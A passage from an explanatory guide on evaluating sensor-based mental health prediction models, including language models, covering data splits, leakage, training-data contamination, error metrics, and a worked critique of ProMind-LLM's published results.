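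The effect on a test can be large. Suppose 1,000 people complete a questionnaire and 200 of them score above the cut-off. If 30% of those 200 have complete sensor data, compared with 60% of the others, the filtered test contains 60 positive cases and 480 negative ones. The share of positive cases falls from 20% to 11%. The remaining 60 high scorers also kept wearing the watch day and night, and their behaviour may differ from that of the 140 who are missing, so a model that finds most of the 60 might not find most of the 140.

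People may answer a questionnaire even when their sensor data are missing, so evaluators can often compare the questionnaire scores of people with complete and incomplete sensor windows. If the two groups differ, a result from complete windows applies only to people with complete data, and the evaluator should also test the model on incomplete windows. The comparison cannot include anyone who also skipped the questionnaire.

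A common way to fill gaps in the data is to replace each missing value with the person's median, but this makes a missing day look like an ordinary one. Evaluators can instead give a language model the gap as "NaN" or describe it in words, and the pattern of gaps may then improve its predictions. To find out how much the pattern helps, they can replace every recorded number with the word "present" and run the test again. If the model still does well, it is using the gaps. This may be legitimate, but a software update that changes how often the phone uploads data could then change the predictions for everyone who installs it.

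A real service would probably also lose more data than research studies do, because ordinary app users are not paid to keep their watches charged. GLOBEM participants could earn up to $245 a year, depending on how well they complied with the study.

### Splitting by record, person or time

After filtering, the evaluator decides which records the model may learn from. The options correspond to different situations in which someone might use the model.

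| Split | Test data | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| By record | Random windows from people who are also in the training data | Can the model fill in a missing questionnaire for someone whose earlier and later answers it has? |
| By time | Later windows from people whose earlier windows are in the training data | Can the model follow an existing user into the coming weeks? |
| By person | All windows from people who are not in the training data | Can the model assess a new user? |
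| By person and time | Later windows from new people | Can the model assess someone who joins next year? |

A record split lets a model train on a person's answers from March and May and then predict the one from April. Few services need this, and it is rarely useful except for filling gaps in a study's surveys. Record splits are popular mainly because they are easy. Software libraries shuffle rows by default, and each row in these datasets is one time window from one person, so the same person can end up in both the training and test sets.

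Feng and colleagues put the earliest 70% of each student's samples into training, the next 10% into a validation set for choosing settings, and the last 20% into the test set. They describe this split as being at the user level, which could suggest that test users were new, but it is a split by time, and every student appears in all three sets. Ji and colleagues do separate people, assigning each participant at random to either training or test.

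Splitting GLOBEM by year does not separate people either, because some students who returned will be in both sets if an evaluator trains on the first three years and tests on the fourth. To test new people in a new year, the evaluator must also remove every returning student from either the training set or the test set. Keeping only the returning students in the test set instead tests the model on the same people at a later time, which can show whether it fails because the person is new or because the year is new.

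Splitting data by time requires a gap between the training and test periods. In the College Experience data, one student contributed 432 samples over a study that ran for about five years. That student's samples are therefore at most about four days apart on average, and neighbouring 14-day windows share around ten days. If the split falls between two neighbouring windows, the model has already trained on most of the first test window's input, along with a questionnaire answer about nearly the same fortnight. Dropping the samples around the boundary, so that the first test window starts after the last training answer, prevents this overlap and loses only a few samples.

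Features can also leak information from the future. The GLOBEM release from Xu and colleagues includes a normalised version of every numeric feature, which subtracts the person's median and divides by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles. These values come from the person's whole record, so a normalised step count from week 3 depends on how much the person walked in week 10. Some features not labelled as normalised have the same problem. The count of significant places visited uses places identified over the entire study, and a measure of daily routine compares each day with all the others. An evaluator can redo the normalisation using only past days, but can't redo the place features because the release contains no raw location data. A strict time split may have to leave the place features out.

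Agents that run code need a similar limit. Wu and colleagues load the full record for their code-running agent, which could include days after the one it has to assess, although the table in their printed GLOBEM example holds only the 14 days before the target day. The program that loads the data should apply the limit, because a prompt instruction to ignore later days may fail without anyone noticing.

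### When a model recognises people

If the same person's data appears in both the training and test sets, a model can predict well by recognising the person and repeating their usual questionnaire answers, without having learned anything about how behaviour relates to depression. Someone's usual wake-up time, step count and number of places visited can distinguish them from most other participants, and many people give similar answers from week to week.

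Consider an invented study of 20 people who each provide ten weekly windows. Ten of them usually score above the cut-off and ten usually score below it. Everyone has one unusual week, in which their answer falls on the other side. Each person walks a characteristic number of steps, but the number has no relation to depression. The model does the following:

1. It finds the person in the training data whose step count is closest to that of the test window.
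2. It looks up that person's most frequent label.
3. It predicts that label.

| Split | Training data | Test data | Expected correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| By record | 160 random windows | The other 40 windows | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| By time | Weeks 1 to 8 from everyone | Weeks 9 and 10 from everyone | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| By person | All windows from 16 people | All windows from the other 4 | 20 of 40 (50%) |

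With a record split, the closest match is another record from the same person, so the model is wrong only in that person's unusual weeks. With new people, the closest match is a stranger who walks about as much, and copying that stranger's label is no better than chance. The four test people here include two who usually score high and two who usually score low. The time split does not expose the problem because the test people also appear in the training data. The four errors are exactly the weeks in which someone's state had changed, so a model with 90% accuracy has detected none of the changes.

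Saeb and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in *The Need to Approximate the Use-Case in Clinical Machine Learning* (2017). They compared splitting data by record with splitting it by person, using a public physical activity dataset and simulated data, and found that splitting by record often greatly overestimated accuracy. They also reviewed studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors and found that almost half had split by record.

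Chaibub Neto and colleagues showed how to measure the effect in *Detecting the Impact of Subject Characteristics on Machine Learning-Based Diagnostic Applications* (2019). Their method shuffles the diagnoses among people but gives all of one person's records the same new label. This removes any real connection between behaviour and illness but keeps the connection between a person and a label. A model that still scores well on a record split after the shuffle must be recognising people. If an evaluator exchanged the participants' complete sequences of ten labels in the invented study, the model would still be right 90% of the time. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found serious effects in several real digital health datasets.

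Later work on depression is consistent with this. Xu and colleagues compared ways of transferring models between their two universities and two years, and found that differences between people were a bigger obstacle than changes in the same person over time.

A language model can learn a test participant's usual answer if it is fine-tuned on that person's data or given few-shot examples from them. A participant code or detailed profile in the prompt can then make the person easier to recognise. Zero-shot use avoids this risk because the model is given none of the training data.

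The risk of testing a model on people it was trained on is greatest in small datasets. Kim and colleagues set aside a tenth of their data for testing and say they sampled it from different participants where possible, but they do not report keeping those participants out of training. PMData has only 16 people, so a test set that covers many of them will almost certainly include people who are also in the training set. Some of the prompts also give the user's age, sex and height. Few groups of 16 contain two men of the same age and height, so a fine-tuned model could learn to predict one man's usual stress score from his profile alone. Their fine-tuned model's low error on stress, 0.21, may therefore come partly from what it learned about these participants in training, as well as from the mood ratings in its input. Testing on each person in turn, with that person's data left out of training,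 would show how much of the low error depends on having trained on the same people.

Normalising each feature against the person's own median hides some of these clues, because someone who usually walks 12,000 steps and someone who usually walks 3,000 both end up near zero. Other clues would remain, such as the rhythm of a student's week or a habit of leaving the watch off on Sundays. Normalisation also removes real differences between people that might be related to depression.

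### Why a service might still test on known people

A person split, which tests a model on people it was not trained on, can be the wrong test for an app that already has six months of someone's sensor data and questionnaire answers, because the app can use that history to assess them. People also differ in which behaviours matter. Feng and colleagues trained a separate model for each student and found that the contribution of time spent on foot ranged from about 2% to 98%. Some of that spread must be noise, since some students had only 61 samples, but it is a good reason to expect a personal model to beat a general one. In the same study, giving neural networks the identity of the student each sample came from raised macro-F1, an average score over the severity classes, by more than 0.3.

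This defence supports splitting by time rather than by record, because a service has only past data from its users. It also means that if the model needs 20 earlier questionnaires, the result applies only to people who have already completed 20. A new user would have to answer questionnaires for about five months before getting that level of accuracy. The evaluator can show this requirement by plotting the error against the number of earlier questionnaires, starting from zero.

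In a person split, the number of people in the training data also matters. A model trained on 15 people may fail on the sixteenth because nobody in training was similar, and the same method might work with 1,500. Poor results on new people in PMData are therefore weak evidence against a method, but a good reason not to release that model to the public.

If a dataset is large enough, reporting results for both splits is more informative than choosing one, because the difference shows how much the model gains from knowing the person. For people who also appear in the training data, the evaluator should separately report accuracy for weeks when a person's answer differed from their usual one. A monitoring service is meant to detect those weeks, and the model in the invented study would get all of them wrong.

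### Public datasets in a language model's training text

Holding people out of fine-tuning does not help if the language model has already learned from their data. Developers train these models on large collections of text, much of it from the web, and rarely publish a full list of sources. Evaluators call it contamination when this text includes test data. All five datasets came out before developers finished training the newest models, so the release dates do not rule out contamination.

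Open datasets are the most likely to end up in a model's training data. PMData is available from its makers, from a repository and from the copy on Hugging Face, and anyone can download LifeSnaps. GLOBEM requires a signed agreement, which makes copying less likely but cannot rule it out. Papers also print example records, such as the 14-day GLOBEM window with the abandoned watch, and crawlers can collect those papers. Evaluators can also cause contamination by sending records to a service that keeps prompts and trains on them. This risk is one reason for PhysioNet's conditions.

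A model trained on the PMData files would not necessarily know the answers, because the dataset stores watch measurements and self-ratings separately. The model would have to connect a person's steps with the stress rating from the same day, then recognise those steps in a differently worded prompt. It is more plausible that contamination takes a milder form, in which a model may have learned from papers that most PMData stress ratings are close to 3. Guessing 3 every time would already give a fairly low error, so this knowledge could help on the benchmark but be useless for people whose ratings follow a different pattern.

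Several tests can detect contamination:

- The evaluator gives the model the first few rows of a data file and asks for the next one. Exact step counts are good targets because they are hard to guess. If about 5,000 values are plausible for a given day, a model without the data would hit the right one about once in 5,000 attempts, and three exact matches in 100 would be strong evidence of memorisation.
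- The prompt contains only the name of the dataset, a participant code and a date, and asks for the questionnaire score. Without sensor data, the model should do no better than someone who knows only how common each score is.
- The evaluator changes details that should not matter, for example by raising every step count by 1% or replacing the participant's code. A sharp drop in accuracy suggests that the model was recognising the record.
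- With an open-weight model, one that users can download and run, the evaluator can measure how probable the model finds a real record compared with 19 copies that have different final digits in the step counts. The real one should come first in about 5% of cases. If it does so in 30%, the model has almost certainly trained on the file.

Failing to find memorised records is weaker evidence than finding them, because commercial models may refuse to reproduce long passages they have memorised, and a model might recall a record only when the prompt matches the original file format. The safest test uses data that no developer could have collected, either because the study ended after the model's training did or because the records never left a secure server. A model may do worse on such data than on an older dataset because the older one contaminated its training, or because the new participants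 are older, use different phones or answer the questionnaire differently. To help tell which, the evaluator can train a conventional model only on the old dataset's training people, then test it on both the old test set and the new data. If its error rises by as much as the language model's, the new data are probably harder. If only the language model gets worse, contamination is the more likely explanation.

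## Measuring errors with precision, recall and other scores

With a label and a clean test set in place, an evaluator can start counting errors. A yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a person's week shows signs of a mental health problem, has four possible outcomes:

- true positive: the label is positive and the model flags the case
- false negative, or miss: the label is positive and the model does not flag the case
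- false positive, or false alarm: the label is negative and the model flags the case
- true negative: the label is negative and the model does not flag the case

Take an invented test set of 200 weekly windows, 20 of them positive. The model flags 30 windows and is right about 15.

| | Label positive | Label negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 165 | 170 |
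| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

All the common scores for yes-or-no predictions come from these four counts. The last column gives the scores for always predicting "no".

| Score | Calculation | Model | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (15 + 165) / 200 | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 15 / 30 | 50% | Undefined |
| Recall | 15 / 20 | 75% | 0% |
| Specificity | 165 / 180 | 92% | 100% |
| F1 | 2 × 15 / (2 × 15 + 15 + 5) | 0.60 | 0 |
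| Balanced accuracy | (75% + 92%) / 2 | 83% | 50% |
| Macro-F1 | (0.60 + 0.94) / 2 | 0.77 | 0.47 |

### What each score hides

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. It does not distinguish between kinds of error, and when positive cases are rare it depends mostly on how many negative cases are classified correctly. Here the model and the rule are equally accurate, although the model finds 15 positive windows and the rule finds none.

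Precision is the share of a model's flags that are correct. It doesn't count missed cases, so a model that flags only the most obvious case can have a precision of 100%. Recall is the share of positive cases that the model flags. It doesn't count false alarms, so flagging everyone gives a recall of 100%. Flagging more people usually raises recall but lowers precision, because the model finds more of the positive cases but also raises more false alarms.

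Specificity, the share of negative cases left unflagged, can look reassuring when negative cases are common. In the example, specificity is 92%, but half of the model's flags are wrong. The model wrongly flagged 8% of the 180 negative windows, which is as many windows as it flagged correctly.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which stays close to the lower of the two. A model with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average would be 0.55. F1 depends on which class counts as positive. For the same 200 predictions, it is 0.60 when people at risk are the positive class and 0.94 when people not at risk are. F1 also ignores true negatives, so the 0.60 would not change if the evaluator added 1,000 easy negative windows and the model classified them all correctly.

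Van Calster, Collins and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), and F1 was the only one that lacked both of the properties they looked for. The first property is that the measure is "proper", which means that a model with the correct probabilities gets the best expected score. The second is that it either measures statistical performance alone or correctly accounts for the consequences of errors. The same finding appears in the journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). Van Calster and colleagues also tested an ovarian cancer model whose probabilities were too low. When they corrected the probabilities, most of the model's scores on improper measures got worse.

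Opitz (2024) is more tolerant in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, arguing that no metric is perfect and that researchers should therefore give reasons for the one they choose. F1 does at least give a low score to the rule that always answers "no". It is more informative when a paper also reports precision and recall, since an F1 of 0.60 can come from 50% precision and 75% recall or from the reverse.

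Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity or, with more than two classes, the average recall across classes. Opitz interprets it as the chance that the model correctly classifies a random case from a randomly chosen class. It does not change when one class becomes more common, if recall for each class stays the same. But it does not measure precision, and the example model has a balanced accuracy of 83% even though half of its flags are wrong.

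Macro-F1 calculates F1 separately for each class and averages the results, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Feng and colleagues use it for their four severity classes, where every type of model they tested was strongly biased towards "normal" and did much worse on the other three. A model that always answered "normal" would have an F1 of zero on three of the four classes, so its macro-F1 could not exceed 0.25 however high its accuracy was. Macro-F1 ignores the order of the classes, though, so it gives no credit for calling a severe case moderate rather than normal.

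Two different formulas share the name macro-F1. Some papers average precision and recall over the classes, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. That gives 0.78 instead of 0.77 in the example, but Opitz cites a proof that the results can differ by up to 0.5. Fewer than a quarter of the 42 overview papers he surveyed from language-processing competitions gave a formula for their metric, and one competing team had tuned its system for the wrong version. The choice of score can also change which system wins. In a competition to classify the sentiment of tweets, the organisers ranked systems by average recall, and the system with the highest accuracy among the top eight came fifth.

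### Scores for ranked and numerical predictions

Some models give each person a risk score instead of a yes or no. The evaluator can then gradually lower the threshold for flagging people and record the errors at each step. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the share of negative cases flagged. The area under the curve, often written AUROC, is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance. Validation studies report the same quantity for questionnaires.

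The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at the same thresholds. Researchers often estimate the area under it (AUPRC) by average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each positive case in the ranked list. For example, a model might rank ten people, two of them positive, and place the positive people first and fourth. The first outranks all eight negative people and the other outranks six, so the ROC area is 14/16, or 0.875. Precision is 1/1 at the first positive person and 2/4 at the other, so average precision is 0.75. Doubling the number of negative people at each score would leave the ROC area at 0.875 but lower average precision to 0.67. Researchers therefore cannot compare average precision between datasets with different shares of positive cases.

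McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the precision-recall area is not always the better measure when positive cases are rare, although many papers claim it is. Correcting a wrongly ordered pair of neighbours improves the ROC area by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but improves the precision-recall area more near the top. The choice therefore depends on which part of the ranking matters most, even when positive cases are rare. A counselling service that can call only the 20 highest-ranked students cares most about the top of the list, whereas a service worried about missing people cares about positive cases lower down.

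The preference for the top of the list can also disadvantage groups in which the condition is less common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with 5% and 1% positive cases, and repeatedly chose the change that most improved the overall area under the precision-recall curve. Ranking improved more within the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it got worse within the 1% group. On four real datasets, the effect appeared where prevalence differed greatly between groups, but results were mixed elsewhere.

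The areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves don't show whether a model's scores can be used as probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted probability by 100 leaves both areas unchanged, even though no patient would then seem to be at risk. Neither area identifies a threshold. If a model answers only yes or no, its ROC area equals its balanced accuracy, so reporting that area adds no information about ranking.

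When the model predicts the questionnaire score itself, the usual measure is mean absolute error, which does not show the direction of the errors or who they affect. In an invented group of 100 people who complete the PHQ-2, 60 score 0, 20 score 1, 10 score 2 and 10 score 5. A model that predicts 0 for everyone has an error of 0.90 points and misses all ten people above the usual cut-off of 3. A model that predicts 1, 2, 1 and 4 for the four groups is off by one point every time, so its error is higher, at 1.00, but it puts all 100 people on the correct side of the cut-off. An evaluator can show this difference by reporting the error separately for people with high scores. Errors on different scales are not directly comparable, because half a point is a larger share of a 1-to-5 stress rating than of a PHQ-2 score, which runs from 0 to 6.

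### How ProMind-LLM works

ProMind-LLM, a system from Zheng and colleagues, is a good example for practising these measures because its results include precision, recall, F1 and accuracy for every model. The system uses a week of sensor data and the person's self-reports to assess whether they may have a mental health problem that needs professional support.

Zheng and colleagues built their system from small open-weight models so that it could run on a user's own device. They tried Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and InternLM2 with 7 billion, and used InternLM2 for their main results. They first trained the models further on about 100,000 research articles on mental health, mixed with twice as much general web text to preserve the models' other abilities. They then fine-tuned them on 112,602 solved examples, about 94% of which came from one collection of social media posts. They also generated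 altered records in which the person plays down symptoms, for instance out of stigma or lack of awareness, but still leaves clues to them. The training data contained no sensor records from the test datasets, so the model could not have learned to recognise the test participants from this training.

In the next component, the model checks whether the sensor data are repetitive or hard to follow, rewrites them, and repeats this for a set number of rounds. The result takes roughly 500 tokens, compared with about 4,000 for the format used in *Health-LLM*. In a published example, a week of data becomes a list of totals and averages, many with the change from previous weeks. The sleep score, for instance, is 77.67, down 1.83 points.

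Zheng and colleagues call the final component causal reasoning. The prompt has the model summarise the self-reports, describe the behaviour and look for links between them. The model then answers what-if questions, such as whether stress would fall if the person slept normally, before answering YES or NO. It has no data on what happened when someone's sleep improved, so this step doesn't measure cause and effect. The step may still improve predictions by making the model consider other explanations.

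The test datasets, PMData and GLOBEM, had no labels for whether someone needed support. Zheng and colleagues assessed each record against professional criteria, and licensed psychological experts refined the assessments. The test is partly circular because the experts considered the same kinds of material that the model receives, including the PHQ-4 on GLOBEM. The scores therefore measure agreement with the experts' judgment of each record.

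### Reading the results

The general models all used the same reformatting and causal prompt as ProMind-LLM. They date from 2024 or earlier, so the comparison doesn't show how current models would rank.

Zheng and colleagues report these results on PMData:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.821 | 0.800 | 0.956 |
| ProMind-LLM | 0.765 | 0.667 | 0.712 | 0.938 |
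| Qwen2-chat-72B | 0.674 | 0.547 | 0.604 | 0.918 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.385 | 0.714 | 0.500 | 0.858 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.786 | 0.314 | 0.449 | 0.923 |
| Llama 3-chat-70B | 0.297 | 0.771 | 0.429 | 0.795 |
| InternLM2-chat-7B | 0.191 | 0.828 | 0.310 | 0.634 |

The same models had these results on GLOBEM:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.663 | 0.955 | 0.783 | 0.867 |
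| ProMind-LLM | 0.646 | 0.939 | 0.765 | 0.859 |
| Qwen2-chat-72B | 0.608 | 0.783 | 0.684 | 0.819 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.505 | 0.918 | 0.651 | 0.747 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.552 | 0.951 | 0.699 | 0.789 |
| Llama 3-chat-70B | 0.579 | 0.833 | 0.683 | 0.807 |
| InternLM2-chat-7B | 0.289 | 1.000 | 0.449 | 0.367 |

The paper's abstract claims "substantial improvements over general LLMs", which is true for most of the comparisons but not for GPT-4o. That general model has a higher F1 than ProMind-LLM on both datasets, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge in their results. ProMind-LLM has a much higher F1 than InternLM2-chat-7B, the standard chat version of the same small model, and also beats open-weight models about ten times its size. Its main achievement is getting close to GPT-4o while being small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, where an answer takes about 15 seconds.

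Accuracy is a poor measure of these results. Zheng and colleagues report that 9.8% of cases in PMData are positive, so always answering "no" would be right about 90% of the time. That is more accurate than seven of the eleven entries in their full table, including GPT-3.5, the InternLM2 and Llama 3 models that were fine-tuned but not trained on research articles, and the Llama 3 model that had both kinds of training. But always answering "no" would identify nobody, so none of those models is worse at finding people at risk.

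The rates also come from few positive cases. On PMData, GPT-4o's scores are consistent with about 32 correct flags, 7 misses and 9 false alarms, and ProMind-LLM's with about 26 correct flags, 13 misses and 8 false alarms. The 0.088 gap in F1 therefore means that GPT-4o found about six more positive weeks and raised one more false alarm. With 39 positive weeks, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 67% to 91% for GPT-4o and 51% to 79% for ProMind-LLM. Both intervals would be wider if they accounted for several weeks coming from the same person. On GLOBEM, the two models' recalls are consistent with finding 63 and 62 of 66 positive cases. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller class.

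Claude 3.5's recall of 0.314 fits 11 of 35 positive weeks, but no whole number of weeks out of 39 gives that value, so the models may not all have been scored on the same weeks. Publishing each model's true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives would show whether they were.

### Different ways of making errors

One recall figure cannot describe a model, because recall can vary widely between datasets. With the same prompt, Claude 3.5 found 31% of the positive cases on PMData and 95% on GLOBEM. The published rates imply that it flagged about 4% of the PMData weeks and 44% of the GLOBEM cases, although the proportion of positive cases is only about two and a half times as high in GLOBEM. One possible reason is that GLOBEM's self-reports include answers about depression and anxiety, while PMData's are wellness ratings such as fatigue, soreness and mood.

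InternLM2-chat-7B had perfect recall on GLOBEM, but it flagged almost nine out of ten cases. Its precision was 0.289, so about seven in ten flags were false alarms. Flagging everyone would have given the same recall and only slightly lower precision, about 0.25.

Zheng and colleagues report that adding the altered records to training raised average recall from 72.6% to 83%, and they interpret the rise as greater resilience to misleading self-reports. But teaching a model that people play down their symptoms could also make it flag more people in general, which would raise recall too. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would also need the change in precision or specificity, and ideally a test on records known to be misleading.

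### What the components add and how to state a gain

Zheng and colleagues removed parts of the system and measured F1 again to see which ones matter, a test called an ablation.

| Model and dataset | Neither | Reformatting only | Causal prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProMind-LLM, PMData | 0.426 | 0.644 | 0.422 | 0.712 |
| ProMind-LLM, GLOBEM | 0.546 | 0.748 | 0.589 | 0.765 |
| GPT-4o, PMData | 0.729 | 0.767 | 0.726 | 0.800 |
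| GPT-4o, GLOBEM | 0.675 | 0.725 | 0.713 | 0.783 |

Reformatting accounts for most of ProMind-LLM's improvement. The causal prompt alone made almost no difference on PMData, but combining it with reformatting added a further 0.068 there and 0.017 on GLOBEM. The PMData gain came from higher recall, which rose from 0.543 to 0.667, while precision fell slightly. Accuracy fell from 0.940 to 0.938, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed the prompt's effect on recall.

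GPT-4o gained less from reformatting, perhaps because a larger model handles long runs of numbers better. In the ablation, GPT-4o with neither component had an F1 of 0.675 on GLOBEM, well below the 0.765 of the complete ProMind-LLM system. This result favors ProMind-LLM as a complete system, but it does not show that the specially trained model is better, because GPT-4o scores higher when it uses the same components.

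Zheng and colleagues state that the two components together improved ProMind-LLM's F1 by 40.2% on PMData. The score rose from 0.426 to 0.712, a difference of 0.286. A percentage increase is normally the difference divided by the old value, which gives 67%. The published 40.2% results from dividing by the new value instead. The same happens elsewhere in the paper:

| Change | Old F1 | New F1 | Absolute gain | Gain relative to old value | Published gain |
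|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both components, PMData | 0.426 | 0.712 | 0.286 | 67% | 40.2% |
| Both components, GLOBEM | 0.546 | 0.765 | 0.219 | 40% | 28.6% |
| Training on research articles, PMData | 0.521 | 0.712 | 0.191 | 37% | 26.8% |

The unusual calculation makes the gains look smaller and prevents comparison with other papers. A doubled score, for example, would appear as a 50% gain. Even a correctly calculated relative gain can mislead when the starting score is low. A rise in F1 from 0.05 to 0.10 is a 100% improvement, but the model is still poor. Giving the old and new scores avoids both problems.

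### Precision when fewer people are at risk

Lower prevalence, meaning a smaller share of people who are truly positive, reduces precision, as it did for the GAD-2 in pregnancy. In a depression example from *The value of screening in patient populations with high prevalence*, one test's precision drops from about 83% to 40% when prevalence drops from 45% to 10%. A published precision therefore applies only to groups with a similar prevalence.

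An evaluator can estimate precision for another group from recall and specificity. Zheng and colleagues do not list specificity in their results, but it can be worked out from the three rates they do give. Let π be the prevalence in the test set, with all quantities expressed as shares of the whole set:

1. True positives are recall × π.
2. Precision is true positives divided by all flags, so false positives are recall × π × (1/precision − 1).
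3. Misses are (1 − recall) × π.
4. False positives and misses together make up all the errors, 1 − accuracy.

Solving for π gives

π = (1 − accuracy) / (recall × (1/precision − 1) + 1 − recall)

For GPT-4o on GLOBEM, the share of positive cases is 0.133 / (0.955 × 0.508 + 0.045), or about 0.251. False positives are 12.2% of all cases. Since 74.9% of cases are negative, the specificity is 1 − 0.122/0.749, or about 0.84.

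The calculation can also be used to check the paper's stated prevalence. Zheng and colleagues report 23.2% for this test set, but the rows of their table give 24.5% to 25.8%. For PMData, they report 9.8%, but the rows give about 10% to 11.5%. These differences don't change the specificity much (it would be 0.85 with the stated prevalence), but they are another sign that the rows may not all cover exactly the same cases.

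Now imagine that a university uses the same system for 1,000 students, 5% of whom are at risk. If recall and specificity carry over unchanged, the result would be:

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 154 | 202 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 796 | 798 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 48 of the 202 flags would be correct, a precision of about 24%, compared with 66% in the published test. Precision falls because far more students could be flagged by mistake, not because the model is worse at telling the two groups apart.

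The assumption that recall and specificity stay the same across groups is often wrong. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that a test typically has lower recall and higher specificity when it is used in a group with lower prevalence than in the original study. People near the boundary between healthy and ill are the hardest to classify. In a low-prevalence group, more of the ill people have mild symptoms close to that boundary, and more of the healthy people are far from it. If GPT-4o's recall fell to 0.80 and its specificity rose to 0.90, it would flag 135 of the 1,000 students, 40 of them correctly. Precision would rise from 24% to 30%, but the system would miss ten students at risk instead of two.

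Recall and specificity are still a better starting point than precision. When there are only a few classes, Opitz recommends reporting recall for each one, because others can use it to estimate precision in other settings. They cannot estimate recall from an old precision figure in the same way.

### Setting a threshold from the costs of errors

If a model gives each person a probability of being at risk, someone has to choose the threshold above which the service acts. Many studies choose the one that gives the highest accuracy or F1 on their data. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, object that this choice contains hidden assumptions about how harmful each kind of error is. Maximising accuracy, for example, treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

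They derive the threshold from the consequences instead. Let B be the benefit of acting when a person is at risk, which is the harm avoided by not missing them, and let C be the harm of acting when the person is not at risk. With a probability p, the expected benefit of acting is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × C. Acting is worthwhile once the benefit is at least as large as the harm, which happens at the threshold

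t = C / (C + B)

In their ovarian cancer example, Wynants and colleagues set the harm of an unnecessary operation at 5 and the benefit of a needed one at 80, which gives a risk threshold of 5/85, or about 6%. At that threshold, the model finds 98% of cancers with a specificity of 61%. At a threshold of 50%, it finds 76% with a specificity of 90%. Because sensitivity depends on the threshold, they write that there is no such thing as "the" sensitivity of a risk model.

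How much a false alarm matters compared with a missed case depends on what a mental health service does after a flag. If it makes a friendly phone call, it might regard finding one person at risk as worth nine unnecessary calls, which gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it carries out a long specialist assessment, each false alarm also delays someone else's care, so it might accept only three false alarms for every two people found, a threshold of 40%. Clinicians and the people being monitored have to discuss these values, because a dataset can't supply them. They may disagree, so Wynants and colleagues recommend reporting results for several plausible thresholds.

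Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit, which judges the result by the same weighing of false alarms against missed cases. It is the share of people correctly flagged minus the share falsely flagged, with the false flags multiplied by t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold. The scores here use numbers of people instead of shares. Of the 1,000 students, the system flags 48 correctly and 154 falsely. With a threshold of 10%, each false alarm counts as one ninth of a correct flag, so the system scores 48 − 154/9, or about 31. Flagging nobody scores 0, and flagging everyone scores 50 − 950/9, or about −56, so the system is clearly worth using for phone calls. With a threshold of 40%, which applies to specialist assessments, each false alarm counts as two thirds of a correct flag. The system then scores 48 − 103, or −55, so the university would do better to flag nobody.

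A model that answers yes or no is better than flagging nobody only if its precision is higher than the threshold. A model with 24% precision is therefore better than flagging nobody at a threshold of 10%, but not at 40%.

If a model gave graded scores, an evaluator could raise the threshold so that it flagged fewer people, to suit the specialist service. This is not possible with ProMind-LLM as tested, because its prompt allows only YES or NO and describes the threshold in words. The prompt says that a few abnormal days are not enough for a YES, but that a consistently abnormal state that is getting worse should lead to a recommendation of professional support. An evaluator could make this wording stricter, but would not know in advance how many fewer people the model would flag. Claude 3.5, for example, behaved very differently on the two datasets under the same instructions.

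Researchers can get a graded score from a language model in several ways. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* compares asking the model to state a probability, reading the probability it assigns to the token for "yes", and training a separate classifier on the model's internal representation of the patient. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* uses token probabilities to calculate areas under the ROC curve and average precision for language models that otherwise give only one of two answers.

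Token probabilities can be more informative than a model's stated confidence. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, GPT-4o's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an ROC area of 0.70, while token probabilities reached 0.87. These were exam questions, however, and being sure of an exam answer is different from knowing how likely a person is to be at risk. With a prompt like ProMind-LLM's, the model also writes a long analysis before it answers. Once that analysis has recommended professional support, the probability of YES may be close to 1 even if the case was doubtful. Running the whole prompt 20 times and counting the YES answers would give some indication of that doubt, but would take 20 times as much computation. Before applying a threshold of 10% or 40% to any of these scores, the evaluator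 would still have to check on labelled cases that about one in ten people with a score of 10% are at risk.

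## Comparing with simple rules and trained statistical models

An average error of 0.50 on a stress scale from 1 to 5 is a poor result if always predicting 3 gives an error of 0.48. Evaluators therefore run simpler methods, called baselines, on the same test cases. A baseline is most informative when it lacks one thing that should help the language model, such as the sensor data.

### The minimum set of baselines

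| Baseline | What it needs | What a model shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Most common class | Class counts from the training data | Its predictions carry some information about who belongs to which class |
| Mean or median score | A sample of scores | Its predictions carry some information about who scores high or low |
| The person's last score | One earlier answer | It improves on assuming that nothing has changed |
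| Questionnaire history without sensing | Several earlier answers | The sensor data add something to those answers |
| Tuned conventional model | The same inputs, with labelled training examples | It uses the data better than a cheaper method does |

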